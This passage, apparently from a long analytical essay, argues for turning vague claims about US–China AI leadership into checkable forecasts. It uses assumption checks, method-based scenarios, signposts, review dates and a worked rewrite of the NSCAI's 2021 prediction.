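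The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that fundamental conceptual breakthroughs are rare and that data on them are too scarce to forecast them by extending past trends. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites a search through the history of technology which found that large sudden jumps are uncommon, but notes that this record may not apply to a big enough paradigm shift. These views do not settle *h*, because they concern jumps in ability, while *h* concerns changes in what developers need, which can happen without a jump.

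At the other extreme, Manifold's *When will the next paradigm in LLMs (after reasoning) be released?*, a tiny play-money market, once put a total probability of 75% on dates before the end of 2026. That implies an *h* of about 0.5 if spread over 2025 and 2026. The question is "fuzzy" by the market's own description, and a handful of traders is weak evidence. A forecaster should therefore publish results for a range of *h*, such as 0.05 to 0.4, and state the definition behind it.

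### Writing down assumptions and what would refute them

In intelligence work, a key assumptions check is a technique for testing the assumptions behind a judgment. According to an online summary of *A Tradecraft Primer*, the CIA's manual of such techniques, analysts review their current view, write out every premise, challenge each one, and keep only those that must be true for the view to hold. The summary's example is the 2002 search for a sniper around Washington, in which investigators settled too early on one kind of suspect.

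For AI, analysts should add a fifth step, which is to write beside each assumption an observation that would refute it. The commissioners, for example, could have written that a system trained on unlabelled text and able to attempt new tasks would refute their assumption about labelled data. They would then have found it much harder to classify GPT-3 as a current application.

The evidence that such techniques improve accuracy is thin. Artner, Girven and Bruce, in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND study, found that American agencies had greatly increased their use of them after the failures over Iraqi weapons but had hardly evaluated them. The few experiments had mixed results:

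- In a study published in 2000, structured testing of hypotheses clearly improved accuracy in one of two experiments with military analysts and had little effect in the other.
- In a 2004 experiment, a technique for comparing rival hypotheses reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits one's view, but only among people without an intelligence background.
- Appointing a devil's advocate sometimes made people more confident in the view they already held.

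In a small sample of real intelligence papers, RAND researchers found that those using structured analytic techniques generally considered a broader range of outcomes. That helps when the danger is an outcome nobody considered, but it doesn't show whether the analysts gave each outcome the right probability.

### Scenarios that differ by method

Scenarios usually differ in what governments do. For example, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants a halt to the most advanced AI work, describes four futures: countries agree on a halt, the American government runs a national project, companies continue with light regulation, or rival states threaten to sabotage each other's projects. Barnett and Scher recognise that the last future depends on how AI is built, because states can watch and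 attack a project more easily while it needs many thousands of advanced chips. But they do not vary the method in their scenarios.

A forecaster of AI leadership could start with the method instead and ask which resources it would make scarce. The table illustrates this approach, and other analysts might dispute the judgments in its third column.

| Method | Scarce resource | Country likely to gain | Early sign |
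|---|---|---|---|
| larger versions of today's models | chips, money and electricity | United States, unless electricity becomes the tighter limit | scores keep rising with training compute |
| a method that needs far less compute | know-how | China, and other followers | a small developer matches the leaders with a tenth of their compute |
| AI systems do most AI research | the strongest unreleased models and chips to run them | United States | the measured lag lengthens at three reviews in a row |
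| models learn mainly from machines acting in the physical world | robots and factories | China | robot data improve general-purpose models |

Artner and colleagues also report two experiments by Tetlock in which developing scenarios made predictions less accurate. A likely reason is that each detailed story seems plausible by itself, so people give the whole set a total probability above 100%. Intelligence specialists answer that their agencies use scenarios to prepare officials for several futures, not to make predictions. A forecaster is making predictions, and so should make the probabilities of the scenarios add up to 100%, including one for "a method not on this list".

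In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi and Pasternak Jørgensen of RAND and Hickman of Metaculus proposed a way to combine the strengths of scenarios and probabilities. Analysts break each scenario into the forces that would produce it, then into observable signals, and then into questions with clear answers. They keep the questions whose answers would be most informative to a decision-maker. Forecasters answer them, and the team re-examines the scenarios when a result contradicts a key assumption. For the second row of the table, a question might be whether, within 12 months, an outside evaluator will find a model that matches the best American one but was trained with a tenth of the compute.

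The method addresses the main weakness of the 2022 INFER questions, which were based on available statistics and so never covered language models. It is still a proposal, and no record yet shows that its forecasts are better. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) argues that probability forecasts should supplement the agencies' existing techniques, but this is also a proposal without such a record.

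### Indicators watched continuously

In the late 2000s the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Pentagon's research office asked the US National Research Council how to forecast disruptive technologies. The council's committee argued in *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) that relying only on historical data overemphasises gradual change and leaves people open to surprise. It thought forecasting was useful more for reducing surprises than for predicting accurately. Its chairman, the venture capitalist Gilman Louie, later sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI).

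The committee's most useful contribution was a set of definitions in the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies—Report 2* (2010):

- An *accountable prediction* has an end date and a proposition that people could test and bet on.
- A *measurement of interest* is a quantity to monitor, often with a threshold that would set off other events.
- A *signpost* is a possible future event that reasonable people would agree had happened, and that is important enough to require a decision.
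- A *persistent forecast* is one that forecasters keep improving as new data and methods arrive.

The committee used batteries as an example of the threshold. An analyst of the car industry might track the cost of storing a unit of energy, expecting electric motors to become practical once it falls far enough. The committee also observed that many technologies become disruptive by crossing a threshold in price or performance, even if they are not new. That describes DeepSeek's cheap open-weight models well, and an analyst watching only for scientific breakthroughs could have missed them.

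The committee recommended auditing past forecasts. It also recommended saving every forecast, question and discarded scenario, because later information might give old ones new meaning. It based this advice on expert judgment and a review of existing systems. One of those systems, which the sponsors had paid for, had not yet produced enough data to assess.

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), by Whittlestone and Anthropic's Clark, made a similar case for AI in the same year as the NSCAI's report. They argued that governments relied on ad hoc expert meetings, which were too slow, and should build permanent teams to measure AI repeatedly. They suggested tracking each actor's share of talent, data, computing power and the means of producing it, which would have been useful before October 2022. But they also proposed judging countries' competitiveness by counting research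 papers, a measure that put China ahead while American companies were building the best models.

Whittlestone and Clark did not want governments to demand access to companies' internal work. They expected important technologies to be visible in research for years before they mattered, which was largely true in 2021. Companies now publish less and hold back some of their strongest models, so a team that monitors only public information could be unaware of the next change of method until a product appears.

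In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, RAND's Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) asked AI companies to track how much of their own research AI systems do. They thought annual assessments would be too slow if major advances came in the late 2020s, and wanted monitoring that detects breaks in a trend as well as extrapolating it. They also proposed triggers for rethinking a plan, including an AI system that can complete a software project of several weeks alone and the automation of more than half of AI research. The second trigger needs a further definition, since half could refer to tasks, working hours or results.

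#### Setting a date for review

A trigger covers only events that someone thought of, so a forecast also needs fixed review dates. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 13 years earlier than in a survey conducted a year before. A forecast that can move so far in a year needs reviewing at least twice a year. At each review, the forecasters should publish the old probability beside the new one and explain the difference. Otherwise they can quietly replace a failed judgment, as the Special Competitive Studies Project did when it changed its judgment from "decades away" to "on the horizon".

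### The commission's forecast, rewritten

The NSCAI's claim that China could overtake America within a decade can be restated as a prediction specific enough to check. The probabilities below are the illustrative ones used above.

| Part | March 2021 wording | Rewritten forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Event and measure | China surpasses the US as the leader in AI | a Chinese developer has the strongest publicly available AI system in two half-yearly tests in a row |
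| Date | within a decade | by 31 March 2031 |
| Probability | "could" | 38% |
| Condition on method | "if current trends do not change" | 60% if the scarce resources stay the same, 35% if they change |
| Condition on policy | none stated | separate probabilities with and without tighter chip controls by the end of 2022 |
| Review | none | every March and September, and within 30 days of a warning sign |

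The tests should measure practical work, such as programming, translation and analysis, so that they stay valid if the method changes. The evaluators should keep some tasks secret and replace them regularly. They should also come from more than one country, because an American government institute would be judging its own country. Even then, the ranking would cover only models that the public can use.

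The policy condition follows advice from Sarma and colleagues, who argue that officials underuse forecasts partly because a probability alone does not show whether an action would change it. The commissioners wanted tighter controls, so they needed to say how much they expected the controls to help.

The forecast also needs warning signs. Someone could have written these in 2021, although knowing what happened made them far easier to choose.

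| Warning sign | Response | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| the US sharply cuts China's supply of advanced chips | use the probability for tighter controls | October 2022 |
| a system trained mainly on unlabelled text becomes a mass-market product | stop treating consumer data as China's main advantage | November 2022, ChatGPT |
| a new kind of training produces gains that other developers copy | drop the 60% and work from the 35% | September 2024, o1 |
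| a Chinese model matches an American one less than a year old with under a quarter of the leaders' compute | raise the estimate of how fast China can follow | December 2024, DeepSeek V3 |

V3 passes the last threshold because it used about a fifth of GPT-4's training compute and scored about as well as the newer GPT-4o.

As of December 2026, no Chinese developer has led the rankings of general ability for long enough to fulfil the forecast. The deadline is a little over four years away, and with *h* at 0.2, the chance of another change of method before then is still about 62%. Unlike the original claim, the rewritten one can be judged true or false in 2031. Its forecast of a 38% chance that China takes the lead will have a Brier score of 0.14 if China has not done so by then, and 0.38 if it has.

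### Two assessments from 2026

JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks*, published in May 2026, compared the United States and China on policy, hardware, models, finance, energy, social and economic effects, and security. Its analysts concluded that America had "a meaningful overall lead" that was narrower and more fragile than people thought. They did not measure the overall lead or give a date by which it might disappear. Their scorecard shows a "medium-term trajectory" based on their own judgment, but gives no length for the medium term.

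They did promise to track leading indicators, and listed developments to watch in each area. For hardware, they were watching whether Chinese factories could expand production of 7 nm and 5 nm chips without extreme ultraviolet machines. This is a good thing to measure, but they set no threshold, such as a number of wafers a month. The clearest dated claim in their hardware discussion is a December 2025 estimate by the bank's research arm that no Chinese lithography company would threaten ASML for at least a decade. That claim remains open until December 2035, and whoever scores it will first have to decide what market share counts as a threat.

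JPMorganChase's analysts wrote that DeepSeek's R1 had exposed the limits of the usual way of comparing America and China. They proposed comparing more things, which gives a fuller picture of the present but no estimate of how likely methods are to change. A better starting point for forecasting is their view that America is betting the best models will bring a lasting advantage, while China is betting that wide adoption will matter more. The analysts could turn either bet into a forecast by giving it a measure, a date and a probability.

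The second assessment is a podcast, so it is unfair to expect a formal forecast. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (June 2026), Kyle Chan and David Edelman, a former White House official, both said the idea of a race oversimplifies the contest. Asked how large the American lead was, Edelman said it depended on whom you ask: "Three months, six months, 18 months." His answer admits uncertainty, but 18 months is longer than any lag Epoch AI measured from 2023 to 2025.

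Chan gave a useful conditional judgment that export controls slow Chinese developers in the near term but push China towards self-reliance later. He gave no date for "later", so nobody can tell when the second effect should outweigh the first. Edelman named a good indicator, the number of American data centres that companies finish compared with the number they announce. He also remarked that nobody will receive "some big memo" when general AI arrives, which is a good reason for forecasters to agree on signposts beforehand, but neither assessment sets any. Recorded Future's 2025 judgment that China was unlikely to surpass America sustainably by 2030 did include a date.

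### Objections

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that the best way to forecast AI is to extend the current trend, because a new method would probably start where the old one stopped and continue at the same rate. The National Research Council committee described a similar pattern in computing, where each generation of hardware improved slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, while the next generation kept the overall trend going. This is a good argument about how capable AI will become, but not about which country will lead, because overall progress can stay smooth while the resources it depends on change. The committee called the switch from one generation to the next "fertile ground" for disruption.

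The number of scenarios also grows quickly. Two possibilities for the method and two for chip policy make four cases, and ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* acknowledges that preparing for every scenario can make it too hard to act. Forecasters can drop most conditions after multiplying each one's probability by its effect. An event with a 5% chance that would move the forecast by 20 points changes the total by only one point. Planners need a different rule, because a scenario too improbable to include in the forecast may still deserve a plan. Sarma and colleagues point out that governments prepare for a crisis over Taiwan even if they think it unlikely.

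A harder problem is that probabilities for rare events rest on very little evidence. Because the decade will happen only once, nobody can show that 35% is right, and a precise number may look more scientific than the judgment behind it. Publishing the range helps. In the example, the result ranges from 35% to 53% depending on *h*, which is wide but much narrower than the range of probabilities "could" might mean. Forecasters can also build a record on the short-term questions attached to the warning signs, though skill at those may not extend to the ten-year forecast.

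Policymakers often want a single answer, and they may ignore it when they get one. fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* cites a study which found that officials essentially ignored the forecasts from American intelligence tournaments. The rewritten claim gives a single number, 38%, for readers who want only that. For other readers, it is more useful to know which decisions don't depend on the number. In January 2026 the Federation of American Scientists held a meeting with two members of Congress on the warning signs of more general AI and on "no-regrets" actions, meaning steps worth taking whichever future arrives (FAS, *January 2026 AGI Global Risk*, 2026). Setting up permanent teams to measure AI would be one such step, because a government needs them wherever the next method is developed, and even if no new method appears.
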